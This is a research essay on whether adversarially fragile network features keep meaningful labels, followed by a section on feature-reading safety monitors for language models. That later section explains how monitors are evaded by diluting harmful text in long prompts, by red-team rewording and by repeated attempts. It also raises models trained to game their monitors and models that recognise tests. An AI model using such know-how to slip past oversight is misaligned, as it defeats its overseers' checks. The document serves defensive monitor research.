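Adversarial training makes it harder for meaningless patterns to trigger a network's features. The evidence is good for image classifiers and reasonable for speech recognisers, provided that the perturbations used in training are too small to change the content. The benefit is mainly in how features respond to unusual inputs. The one direct test of single units found no practical improvement on ordinary photographs. For language models, the evidence so far concerns the number of active latents and connections, not their meaning.

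The link is weaker in the other direction, from meaningful features to robustness. The bird-head neuron in VGG-16 had a clear label and was still easy to fool, so choosing features that people can name does not protect against attack. Making a whole network more like a brain may improve robustness because, unlike labeling a feature, it changes what the network computes. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* describes an earlier experiment in which networks trained to match recordings from monkey IT became more robust and also behaved more like people.

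## Whether a fragile feature can still be meaningful

When a unit labelled "dog" fires on a picture of a pressure gauge, researchers can call the response an error and keep the label, or they can decide that the label was wrong. The argument for dropping the label has four steps:

1. To label a unit "dog" is to claim that it responds to dogs.
2. A change too small to see does not alter what a picture shows, so the altered gauge is still a gauge.
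3. The change makes the unit fire.
4. The unit therefore responds to something other than dogs, and the label is false.

Experiments on networks leave little doubt that responses change in this way, but the other steps of the argument are open to question. Even if the argument works, it shows only that one label is false. A different label might fit the unit, so showing that the unit has no meaning at all would take a further argument.

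### What a label claims

A single altered activation refutes the label "responds to dogs" only if the label means that the unit always fires on dogs and never on anything else. Researchers have no evidence for a claim that strong, because they base labels on the inputs that activate the unit most strongly and on averages over ordinary inputs. At best, this evidence shows that the unit usually fires on dogs and rarely on anything else, which an occasional failure does not contradict.

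Almost every ordinary photograph may have a slightly altered version that disrupts the feature, but random changes would almost never produce it. A claim about what the feature usually detects therefore remains true for ordinary photographs and random variations on them, though it would be false if many of the pictures came from an attacker.

The weaker claim can also be true by accident. If every dog in a collection of photographs wore a collar, a collar detector would usually fire on dogs. Counting how often a detector fires on dogs therefore cannot establish that it fires because of the dog, as a dog detector must.

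We could also define what a unit responds to as whatever makes it fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls the corresponding view of the mind the crude causal theory. On this theory, a mental representation means whatever causes it. Suppose someone glimpses crumpled paper and takes it for a cat. Their representation would mean "cat or crumpled paper", and they would have made no mistake. Likewise, the unit would mean "dog or altered gauge" and could never be wrong. A representation can be wrong only if its meaning includes some of its causes and excludes others.

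### Whether the content stayed the same

The picture's content is most likely to have stayed the same when the changes are smallest. Larger changes designed with the help of a robust network often made people see a different animal, and a detector whose response also changes in those cases may be correct.

A sharp response is also correct when the content depends on a small difference. Suppose a unit detects whether a gauge's needle is in the red zone. If the needle is a black line 20 pixels long and one pixel wide on a white dial, moving it into the red zone changes 40 pixels, and the L2 size of the change is √(40 × 3) ≈ 11. Random noise of that size would not change the gauge's reading. The unit should respond to the needle's movement and ignore the noise, so it would be excessively invariant if it remained stable under every change of that size.

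Whether the content has changed can also depend on who is looking. *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (Buckner, 2020) gives the example of animals with four types of colour receptor, where most people have three. Two patches of a bird's plumage can look the same to most people and very different to another bird. If someone recoloured a feather in a way that only birds could see, a change in the response of a bird's neuron would be correct.

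People can recognise a dog, so their judgement can settle whether an altered picture shows one. A label for the invented cat-and-dog readout could instead describe what it measures, which is a pattern of slightly brighter and darker pixels. An attack adds that pattern to the picture, and the readout correctly registers it. The argument would then show that the label "dog" is wrong, but the readout would still have an exact meaning.

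### Whether a single unit carries the meaning

If many units represent dogs jointly, as Lonnqvist and colleagues suggest for categories in monkey IT, the label on one unit may be false even though the network still represents dogs reliably. This reply works only when the attack doesn't change the network's answer. Later layers compute that answer from the activity of a whole layer, so an attack that changes it from "gauge" to "dog" must also have changed whatever aspect of the joint activity determines it.

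### What a detector is for

A smoke alarm that steam sets off is still a smoke alarm because its function is to detect smoke. Teleological theories of mental content apply the same idea to brains. On most of these theories, a biological part's function is the past effect that led selection to favour parts of that kind. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helped earlier animals survive. A part can fail to perform its function and still have that function, and Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, points out that devices sometimes have to work under conditions that are not normal for them.

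If a unit's function is to detect dogs, an altered gauge is an abnormal condition, and the unit misrepresents the gauge as a dog when it responds. The unit can make this error only if it means "dog", so the error is no evidence that it lacks meaning. But the theories disagree about how a detector's function determines what it represents.

In Fred Dretske's theory, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state indicates a condition only if, in the circumstances, the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor in a neighbourhood where only visitors ring. If people began making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels started pressing them, the ringing would no longer indicate a visitor, though indicating one could still be its function. Dretske's definition of indication is hard to apply to networks, because a typical unit that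 responds to dogs also fires on some pictures without dogs, even during training, and so never strictly indicates a dog.

Ruth Millikan requires less reliability and looks at the systems that use a representation to determine its content. On her account, the content is the condition that had to hold for those systems to do what selection favoured them for doing. Karen Neander looks instead at how the representation arises. She holds that the content of a sensory system's representation is whatever selection favoured the system for responding to.

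The standard test case is the frog, which flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. On Millikan's theory, the frog's visual state means "frog food", because snapping helped earlier frogs only when there was food to catch. A frog that snaps at a moving dot has therefore misrepresented the dot as food. On Neander's theory, the state means something like "small, dark and moving", because the frog's visual system cannot detect nutrients and so selection could not have favoured it for detecting them. On this theory, the frog has represented the dot correctly.

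Niko Tinbergen's experiments with herring gull chicks raise the same issue. Chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, but they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of the parent's head. The chick either mistakes the rod for a bill or correctly detects a strong example of the visual pattern it responds to. The experiments show that a detector can respond most strongly to something other than what it evolved to find, just as altered photographs activated the monkey's IT sites more strongly than images from the sites' preferred categories did. The rod is not an adversarial perturbation, though, because people can easily tell it from a bill.

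Paul Pietroski invented a case that is closer to an attack. Creatures called kimu acquire a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy seeing red, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from predators that hunt in the valley. Selection favours the brain state only because of this protection, so on Millikan's theory it means that no predators are around. Pietroski objects that if someone planted a red flag among the predators, the kimu would eagerly go to it. He thinks it is more natural to conclude that the state means "red". The red flag works like an adversarial perturbation because it supplies the cue without the condition that made the cue useful.

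The two theories would also assign different meanings to a unit in a network. Suppose a "dog" unit responds to the texture of dogs' noses, and an attacker activates it by adding a faint trace of that texture to an image of a gauge. On a theory like Millikan's, the unit means "dog", because its activity helped the network only when a dog was present, so its response to the gauge is an error. On a theory like Neander's, the unit means "nose texture", so its response is correct because the texture is in the image.

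*How Frogs See the World* proposes choosing between theories by how well the contents they assign fit the best scientific explanations of behaviour. It argues that "frog food" fails this test because that description leaves out the visible properties that guide the frog. The same test would favour "nose texture" for the unit, since that label predicts what happens when the texture appears without a dog, or a dog without the texture. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* notes that people disagree about whether certain neurons represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot, but are reluctant to call the content indeterminate.

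Jerry Fodor objected that selection cannot distinguish properties that always occur together. If all the small, dark, moving things in a pond are flies, a frog benefits equally from snapping at flies and from snapping at small, dark, moving things. The usual answer is that selection depends on causes. Every heartbeat makes a sound, but hearts exist because they pump. This answer does not settle the frog's case, because detecting a dark moving spot and swallowing food both helped the frog survive. A dog unit has the same problem, since both its response to a texture and the presence of a dog contributed to the network's success in training.

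### Whether training supplies a function

These theories protect a network's labels only if training gives its units functions, as evolution does for the parts of animals. Several of their supporters accept that learning can do this too. In Stich's summary of Dretske's account, conditioning makes an inner state cause a movement because the state indicates something, and indicating that thing then becomes the state's function. Training similarly strengthens the connection from a unit to the answer "dog" because the unit tends to be active when that answer is correct.

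The analogy between training and natural selection is imperfect because natural selection works on a population of competing variants, whereas training repeatedly adjusts a single network. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Justin Garson has argued that selection can occur without copying if some items last longer than others because of their effects. Training might meet this looser condition, but philosophers have not agreed on how far to extend the idea of selection.

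Even if training does give units functions, whether a response is an error depends on what made the feature fragile. If the altered gauge activates the dog unit through overlapping features, the response is a side effect, like the sound of the heart, because training never favoured the unit for responding to those features. But if the unit relies on a brittle pattern that predicts dogs, training strengthened its response to that pattern. On a theory like Neander's, the unit is then performing its function when it responds to the pattern in a gauge. Researchers rarely know which explanation applies to a particular unit, so they can't yet say whether its response is an error.

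There is less reason to think that sparse autoencoder latents have functions that match their labels. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a network's activations using few active latents, and nothing in that objective refers to the Golden Gate Bridge. The function of the bridge latent is at most to help reconstruct the activations produced by inputs about the bridge.

A probe has the clearest function because a researcher chooses the property and trains the probe to detect it. The designer's purpose can explain a probe's meaning, as it can a smoke alarm's, because the designer already has a mind. Philosophers can't explain how minds first come to have meaning in the same way, since purposes are themselves mental.

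A deeper objection is that history seems irrelevant to what a detector means now. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact copy of himself that forms by chance when particles collide. Swampman has no evolutionary or personal history, so on these theories nothing in his brain has a function and none of his states has content. Some defenders accept this result. If two networks had identical weights, one through training and one by coincidence, the theories imply that only the trained network's units would mean anything, although both networks would respond identically to every picture. That distinction doesn't help anyone predict a unit's behaviour. Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* also criticises theories that base content on an agent's evolutionary or learning history, and proposes a forward-looking alternative.

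In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) argues that theories such as Dretske's and Millikan's have trouble allowing for errors that happen the same way every time. Colour experience might be an example, if objects turned out to have no colours. A similar problem would arise for a network trained on photographs in which every wolf was labelled "dog". The network's dog unit would have helped during training by responding to wolves as well as dogs, so its function would include both. People would call the response to a wolf a mistake, but under a theory based on function it would be correct.

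### Artefacts that carry information

Researchers have debated whether the patterns behind adversarial examples are real or just noise. Buckner suggests some may be artefacts, systematic patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world. For example, the pitch of a train's horn drops as the train passes. A naive listener might think the horn itself had changed, but someone who understands this Doppler effect can use it to work out the train's speed.

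The other main example comes from mathematics. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding smooth waves together. The sum overshoots wherever the signal jumps suddenly, and adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump without removing it. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. Buckner suggests it could help someone measuring the frequency of a heartbeat but seriously mislead someone using the signal's voltage to set a pacemaker.

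On this view, a false response can still be informative if people know what it is evidence of. For example, the bird-head neuron in VGG-16 was misleading about the content of altered images, but it was still good evidence of the network's answer.

Buckner also compares some fragile features with Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green before a certain date or blue after it. Every green emerald seen before that date fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Nakkiran's point about features that differ only on inputs close to the data raises the same puzzle, because "dog" and "dog in ordinary pictures, or anything with the right faint pattern" fit all the ordinary evidence equally well.

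Buckner regards a mixture of a good feature and a meaningless one as an unwanted artefact, because a cleaner feature would predict at least as well. Sums of many weak patterns may be worth keeping for scientific use, even if people can't understand them.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as an artefact. Buckner acknowledges that if artefacts are errors, the same overshoot can be an artefact for one purpose and useful information for another. Researchers therefore can't settle what a feature means by calling its response an artefact, and still have to find out how the response arises. Buckner recommends analysing the same data with many different methods, since a pattern that appears with all of them is less likely to be an artefact. But networks trained on similar data can share artefacts. For example, some of the networks that Stevinson and colleagues trained separately arranged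 their overlapping features almost identically.

Buckner also hopes that features people can't understand might have other explanatory virtues, such as insensitivity to background conditions. Fragile features are unlikely to have that virtue, because small changes in the background disrupt them.

### Labels that fail nearby

On a stability view, a label that fails on nearby inputs was never the right description. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) come close to this view in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, arguing that an interpretation should hold for inputs unlike the training data as well as for similar ones. They imagine a network that translates English into Spanish and was trained on examples in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the network choose the masculine article "el".

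The examples support the labels "doctor" and "male" equally well. If the neuron detects doctors, the network is inferring gender from a profession, which may be an unwanted bias, whereas if it detects men, the network is just expressing a gender given in the text. Nothing in the training data can distinguish the two labels, but a sentence about a female doctor could.

This case shows that a label can fit all the ordinary data and still be wrong. But unlike an adversarial perturbation, a sentence about a female doctor changes the content, and the two labels lead to opposite predictions about it. An imperceptible change to a gauge is evidence against the label "dog", but it supports another label, such as "wolf" or "fur", only if researchers can identify what the change added.

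The strongest objection to the stability view is that it would make almost every label false. Units in ordinary image classifiers generally fail on nearby inputs, and so did the monkey's IT sites. If all their labels are false, then "dog" is no more accurate a label for a unit that responds to nearly every dog than for one that fires at random. Supporters could require stability only under certain changes, but they would then have to say which changes matter, and the label would apply only within those limits.

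### Explaining within a range

Philosophers of science have faced the same problem, because many useful generalisations have exceptions. *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward, 2000) argues that a generalisation can explain without holding everywhere. It has to be invariant, meaning that it still holds under at least some interventions on the things it relates. If a generalisation relates X to Y, an intervention on X is a change to X that can affect Y only through X.

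One example, from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, is the relation between how far a driver presses the gas pedal and the car's top speed on a flat, dry road. The relation fails on a hill, in a headwind, after a mechanic adjusts the engine, or if the driver presses hard enough to break the pedal. Woodward calls it "relatively fragile", but within its range it still explains the car's speed, because it shows how fast the car would have gone if the driver had pressed the pedal less. Engineering principles give a deeper explanation that also covers hills and headwinds. In Hitchcock and Woodward's account, a generalisation explains more deeply if it holds over a wider range.

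Two things can be regularly related without one explaining the other. A barometer's reading falls before a storm, but moving the needle by hand does not change the weather, so the falling reading does not explain the storm.

This suggests testing the dog unit by replacing the dog in a photograph with a cat while keeping the lawn, the lighting and the collar. If the unit stops firing, its response depends on the dog, at least in such photographs. If it keeps firing because of the lawn or the collar, dogs predict its firing without causing it, as barometers predict storms. But it is hard to replace a dog without also changing fur, edges and colours that might matter separately.

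An adversarial perturbation changes the picture without adding or removing a dog, so in Woodward's terms it changes the background conditions. If the unit then fails, its relation to dogs holds only under some conditions, like the gas pedal's relation to speed. The failure does not show that the unit never responded to dogs.

Woodward also recommends stating the range over which a generalisation holds separately from the generalisation itself. Physicists expect the equations of general relativity to fail at extremely small distances, but they do not add that exception to the equations, because it would not describe what happens there. Similarly, describing a feature as one that "responds to dogs except in adversarially altered pictures" rules out counterexamples among altered pictures, but does not predict how the feature responds to them.

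People can use a generalisation without knowing exactly where it stops holding. Biologists successfully used Mendel's law, under which each of a parent's two gene copies has an equal chance of entering an egg or sperm cell. They found the exceptions, such as a gene for taillessness in house mice, by testing individual cases. But people do need to know that the generalisation holds for the case they are explaining. This is especially hard to tell with altered pictures, because they look like ordinary ones.

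Which changes matter depends on the subject. Economists once observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. Robert Lucas argued that a government could not exploit this relation for long, because people would come to expect the inflation and change their behaviour. Economists consider this failure far more important than one caused by a nuclear war. For a unit that sorts holiday photographs, changes in lighting and camera matter most, while deliberate perturbations matter if someone has a reason to fool it.

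The account has a weakness if a wider range always makes a better explanation. The network's own weights give an exact formula for the unit's response to every possible picture, including altered ones, so the formula has a far wider range than the label "dog". But it would not help anyone understand why the unit fired. Franklin-Hall (2016) makes a general objection of this kind in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, arguing that Woodward's approach favors explanations at the wrong level of detail. *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability* (2022) also disputes his account of which facts are relevant to an explanation.

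In *Causation in Biology*, Woodward (2009) discusses another virtue, proportionality, which concerns whether the description of a cause contains irrelevant detail. If the unit fires on dogs of every breed and colour, "dog" is more proportional than a list of pixel values. Franklin-Hall examines whether proportionality or stability can rescue the approach, so this reply is disputed. Either way, we can't choose the best label by range alone.

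Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, argue that "stability" covers two separate explanatory virtues, which they call breadth and guidance. A related distinction applies to labels. A label known to hold only for daylight photographs can be safer to use than one that holds much more widely but fails in cases nobody has identified.

### Three claims about a feature

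People may claim that a labelled feature detects something, produced an output, or would respond in a certain way if the input changed. Fragility affects each of these claims differently.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed | Does it survive fragility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the feature detects | "This unit detects dogs" | The response changes when researchers change the dog and little else | Yes, within a stated range |
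| Why an output occurred | "The network answered 'dog' because this unit fired" | The answer changes when researchers suppress the unit | Yes, even for an altered gauge |
| What would happen under a change | "The unit would still fire if the picture changed slightly" | The change is of a kind that researchers have tested | Only for changes within the range |

Suppose the network labels an altered picture of a gauge "dog", and suppressing the unit restores the answer "gauge". The unit's activity then explains the answer, even though the picture contains no dog. Woodward points out that a particular event can be explained without a general law, as when a short circuit causes a fire. But "the network answered 'dog' because it saw a dog" is false. That explanation also depends on the link between the picture and the unit, which the attack broke.

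To learn how the unit affects the model's output on the altered picture, researchers would have to suppress it on that picture. An attack changes many units at once, so the unit may not have the same effect there as it does on ordinary photographs.

Claims about possible changes, such as "a small change would not affect the answer", have to specify the type of change as well as its size. For a linear readout whose weight vector has length 1, such as the cat-and-dog example, no change with an L2 size below 0.6 can reverse the sign of a readout of 0.6. A well-chosen change slightly larger than that can reverse it, but a random change of the same size almost never will. In a deep network, the limit is harder to calculate from the weights.

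### A label with its range stated

With its range stated, the label "dog detector" might become the following record, in which all the figures are invented:

- Label: responds to dogs.
- Range: unaltered daylight photographs. The unit fires on 92% of those with a dog and 2% of the rest.
- Replacing the dog: the unit stopped firing in 46 of 50 photographs when another animal took the dog's place and the scene stayed the same.
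- Random noise: almost no effect up to an L2 size of 10.
- Chosen changes: these can switch the unit on or off. The smallest successful change found so far had an L2 size of 0.8.
- Effect on the answer: suppressing the unit changed the answer "dog" in 30 of 50 photographs.
- Not tested: drawings and photographs taken at night.

The label is as short as before, and researchers can revise the range without rewriting the label. For example, if they find a successful change of size 0.5 with a better search, they only need to correct the entry for chosen changes.

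Other results would be a reason to change the label. Suppose the unit also fired on cushions with the texture of a dog's nose, and the altered gauges that activated it contained faint traces of that texture. "Dog-nose texture" would then be a better label than "dog", because it would explain both these responses and the ordinary ones. If researchers could find nothing that the altered gauges had in common, they would have no better label than "dog" and could keep using it for unaltered daylight photographs.

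## What fragility means for monitors that read features

A feature can be reliable enough to explain how a language model usually works but too fragile to use in a monitor. A label that holds only for a stated range of inputs can be enough for an explanation, because whoever gives the explanation can check that the input falls within that range. A monitor has to work on every input it receives, including those written to evade it.

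### From activation to alarm

While a language model reads a request, a feature-level monitor measures the activity of one or more features, combines the measurements into a score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the rule for a probe as

alarm if σ(f(X) + b) > τ

where X stands for the model's activations on the request, f is the probe, b is a constant and τ is the threshold. The function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The model computes the activations anyway, so the monitor costs very little to run.

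A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. Harmful requests are rare, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than correct ones. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, they counted a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

The way a monitor combines scores from different tokens also affects what it detects. Suppose a harmful instruction is 20 tokens long, each token scores +5, and the alarm threshold is 0. On its own, the instruction has an average score of 5. If it comes with 980 tokens of ordinary computer code that score −1 each, the average falls to (100 − 980)/1,000 = −0.88, and the alarm doesn't trigger. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average over every ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest,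 so the instruction would still score 5.

The group compared this probe with one that averages over the whole request, and with Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to read the request and judge it:

| Type of input | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short harmful requests missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
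| Harmful conversations of several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Ordinary very long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless short questions about security flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

Someone who tested the averaging probe only on short requests would think it adequate. But using the highest score instead can cause false alarms, because a long harmless text gives a few tokens many chances to score highly by accident. One probe that kept only the highest-scoring tokens missed none of the harmful requests in long prompts but flagged 44% of the ordinary long prompts.

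A monitor also depends on its features being active whenever the concept is present, and the usual tests of a label don't check this. But a monitor doesn't need features that people can describe. A probe can detect harmful requests even if nobody understands which properties of the text it uses.

### Three settings with different requirements

How reliable a monitor has to be depends on whether anyone wants it to fail. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) draws a similar distinction for explanations of automated decisions. In a cooperative context, such as when a company and doctors develop a tool for recognising skin cancer, everyone wants the most helpful explanation. In an adversarial context, the parties' interests conflict. A bank that has refused someone a loan may have to explain why, but it has an incentive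 to give an explanation the applicant can't contest. Several explanations can fit the same decision, so the bank can pick the one that suits it.

Li and colleagues applied this distinction to sparse autoencoders. With a monitor, however, the conflict is usually between the operator, who wants an accurate reading of the features, and the person who writes the input, who wants an inaccurate one. Training the model can also make the readings less accurate, even if nobody intends it to.

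In the mildest setting, people word their requests in different ways without trying to avoid the monitor. The monitor needs to perform well on average across the requests people actually send, so a fragile feature can be good enough if the wordings that defeat it are rare. Ordinary variation still causes problems, though. According to *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), unrelated concepts become active in GPT-2 as the share of mistyped words rises, which could set off false alarms. Lee and colleagues describe a "refusal" feature that researchers found in chat-formatted text but that failed to generalise to web text. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), both linear probes and sparse autoencoders failed on combinations of features withheld from training.

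A threshold can fail even when a probe still ranks requests fairly well. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. An operator therefore has to set the threshold using examples from the setting where the monitor will run.

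Average performance is the wrong measure when a user is searching for a failure, because the user needs only one wording that gets past the monitor. Kramár and colleagues found that their selected probe missed 8.6% of short harmful requests but 42.5% of those that an automated red team (a system that plays the attacker) had rewritten.

A high average catch rate is less reassuring when someone can try repeatedly. If a monitor catches 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. But that person would set off about 99 alarms. An operator who looks at the user's whole record could notice the alarms long before the hundredth attempt, unless the user can practise on a copy of the system. Kramár and colleagues mention such user-level strategies as a supplement to their probes.

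In the third setting, training rewards a model for getting low scores from its monitor. *Rogue AI agents* raises the concern that models will learn to game an internal monitor if their deployment depends on its scores. A low score would then no longer show that the monitored behaviour is absent, since training might have changed the features that the monitor reads.

Training unrelated to the monitor seems to do less damage. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, then applied them to later versions trained for reasoning or chat. The direction that represented harmfulness had rotated by up to 35 degrees, but the probes ranked requests about as well as before. This is partly because a readout along the old direction still picks up cos 35° ≈ 82% of a signal along the new one. These results offer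 little reassurance about training that rewards a model for not triggering the monitor, because such training could specifically favour changes that reduce the readout.

### A rare latent as an alarm

Even paraphrase, the mildest case, could make a monitor miss many harmful requests. Suppose a rare latent catches 1,000 harmful requests in their original wording, and people then reword all of them. Huang and colleagues measured 0.585 retention under paraphrase for rare latents in one autoencoder for GPT-2 Small. They did not test harmful requests, but if the same figure applied, the latent would catch 585 of the reworded requests and miss 415.

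An operator could add two more latents that also caught all the original requests, and raise the alarm if any of the three is active. If each has the same retention and they fail independently, all three miss a request with probability 0.415³ ≈ 0.071. The monitor would then catch about 929 requests.

False alarms increase as well. If each latent is active on 1% of harmless requests, independently of the others, at least one of the three is active on 2.97%. The operator could instead require at least two active latents. The last column of this table assumes that one request in 10,000 is harmful and that people have reworded all of them:

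| Rule for the alarm | Reworded requests caught, out of 1,000 | Harmless requests flagged | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | 585 | 1% | 1 in 172 |
| Any of three latents | 929 | 2.97% | 1 in 321 |
| At least two of three latents | 626 | 0.03% | 1 in 6 |

If the three latents were independent, requiring two of them to activate would catch slightly more harmful requests than using one, with far fewer false alarms. Every figure for three latents relies on that assumption, but latents that read the same activations are unlikely to be independent. A rewording that weakens the language model's own representation of the harmful content may keep all three from activating, and a harmless novel about a computer break-in may activate all three.

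Suppose a fifth of the rewordings deactivate all three latents, and the remaining failures are independent. Each latent still catches 585 requests, but the rule that needs only one active latent now catches about 784 instead of 929. If the latents always failed together, the rule would catch only 585. Shared causes of failure therefore put the real figure between 585 and 929. It could exceed 929 only if one latent tended to activate when another failed to, as sometimes happens when two latents compete for the last place in a TopK autoencoder.

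The three latents no longer fail independently when someone chooses the input to cause a failure, because that person can search for a wording that activates none of them. The figure of 929 describes ordinary rewording and doesn't measure how hard that search would be.

### Comparing latents with probes

When developers can name a harm in advance, a probe trained directly on the model's activations usually detects it better than a monitor that reads features. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues, which found that probes built on autoencoder latents rarely did better than probes on the full activations. The exceptions included cases with few training examples, unreliable labels or a change in the kind of input. In a more extreme case from physics, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation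 model* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted errors in the model's estimates of direction with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single latent passed the researchers' tests for that task. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking.

The main advantage of latents is that people can read the resulting rule. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) built small logical rules from the latents of Gemma 2 9B, such as "A or B is active, and C is not". Across 24 tasks, rules with an average of 3.8 latents were right 80.5% of the time, compared with 81.7% for probes that used all of the roughly 16,000 latents in one layer. The best probe on the full activations was more accurate than the small rules, but nobody could read how it reached its decisions. The rules also exposed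 shortcuts in the datasets, which a developer would want to find before relying on a monitor.

The small rules could use latents from every layer and token, while the larger probes read only one layer at the last token. Under the same restriction, rules of up to five logical operations scored 7.6 points lower than the larger probes.

The effect of fragility on such rules depends on how they combine features. If A and B each have a retention of 0.585 and fail independently, a rule that needs both to be active keeps only 34% of its detections after rewording, whereas a rule that needs either one keeps 83%. Requiring C to be inactive adds another way to fail, because a wording that activates C prevents the alarm even if A and B still work. The operator and anyone else who obtains a readable rule can see these weak points.

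Latents are also useful when developers have no examples of the harm they want to detect. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* tested detectors that learn only from safe text and flag departures from it. On language models with at least eight billion parameters, one such detector had an average AUROC of 0.692 using the full activations and 0.806 using autoencoder latents. That is a considerable gain, but a detector of this quality would still raise many false alarms if harmful requests were rare.

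Finding a latent that matches a harm is weak evidence that it will detect that harm reliably. An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of latents, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that some of them will match a concept by chance. In its experiments, classifiers built from a few selected latents remained accurate even when core parts of the autoencoder were random and untrained. An operator who picks the best latent should therefore test it on examples that weren't used to choose it.

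Li and colleagues did not aim their attacks at probes, but probes are also vulnerable, since 42.5% of rewritten requests got past a carefully designed one.

### What a monitor adds to the model's own refusal

Many language models already refuse harmful requests, so an internal monitor is useful only if it catches harmful requests that the model would answer. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this with 38 ways of reading harmfulness from activations on reworded requests in 15 language models. For a fair comparison, they set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model refused.

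Monitors that read the activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful requests, while the model refused 32%. However, the activations at that point may already reflect whether the model will refuse. A monitor that relies on this signal could still catch requests that the model nearly refused, but it would miss those that the model was not close to refusing, where a second check matters most.

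To find out what the monitors were reading, the group compared models in pairs, using requests that one model refused and the other answered. Because the two decisions were opposite, a score that depended only on the request could not agree with both. The group measured how closely each model's score followed its own decision, on a scale where 0 means no tendency to do so. A direct reading of the model's probability of refusing scored 0.45 to 0.49. The monitors that read activations just before the reply followed each model's own decision, and across all 38 monitors, those that followed it more closely gained more over the refusals. Part of the gain was an artefact of the scoring, which relied on stock phrases and so counted some hedged or unusually worded refusals as answers.

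Monitors that read the activations at the end of the user's request were largely independent of the model's decision, as a second check should be. But they caught fewer harmful requests than the model itself refused. In all 15 models, a simple classifier based on the words in the request ranked requests by harmfulness better than Latent Guard, an existing monitor of this type. Newer probes did about as well as classifiers trained on a standard numerical summary of the text.

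*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports a similar result. Its probes clearly beat word-based detection on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set. Access to a model's internals therefore doesn't guarantee information beyond what a simple reading of the text provides.

### Use in deployment and audits

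Developers have nevertheless begun to use probes in products. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed Google DeepMind's deployment of probes to guard against misuse in public versions of Gemini. Autoencoder features have also had at least one practical use. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) cites a 2025 report by the interpretability company Goodfire and the Japanese company Rakuten on detecting personal data with probes built from these features.

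*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that guards against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of conversations, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to defeat it, nobody found a single method that got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how well the first probe would work by itself.

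In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor (2026) and four colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, drew on interviews with 25 experts. They call methods that examine a model's internal representations a "promising backstop" but think these methods are not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Developers have started to deploy linear probes for some purposes, while auditors use more advanced tools only experimentally.

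Probes can also help auditors interpret a model's behaviour in tests. According to *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B could distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts, and classified current safety evaluations as tests. If a model represents an evaluation as a test, its good behaviour there may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

The conflict that Bordt and colleagues described can recur in an audit. If a developer chooses which features to show an auditor as evidence that a model is safe, the auditor is in much the same position as the loan applicant. Their advice to test decisions directly applies well here, since an auditor can give the monitor new harmful and harmless inputs and count its errors without trusting the developer's labels.

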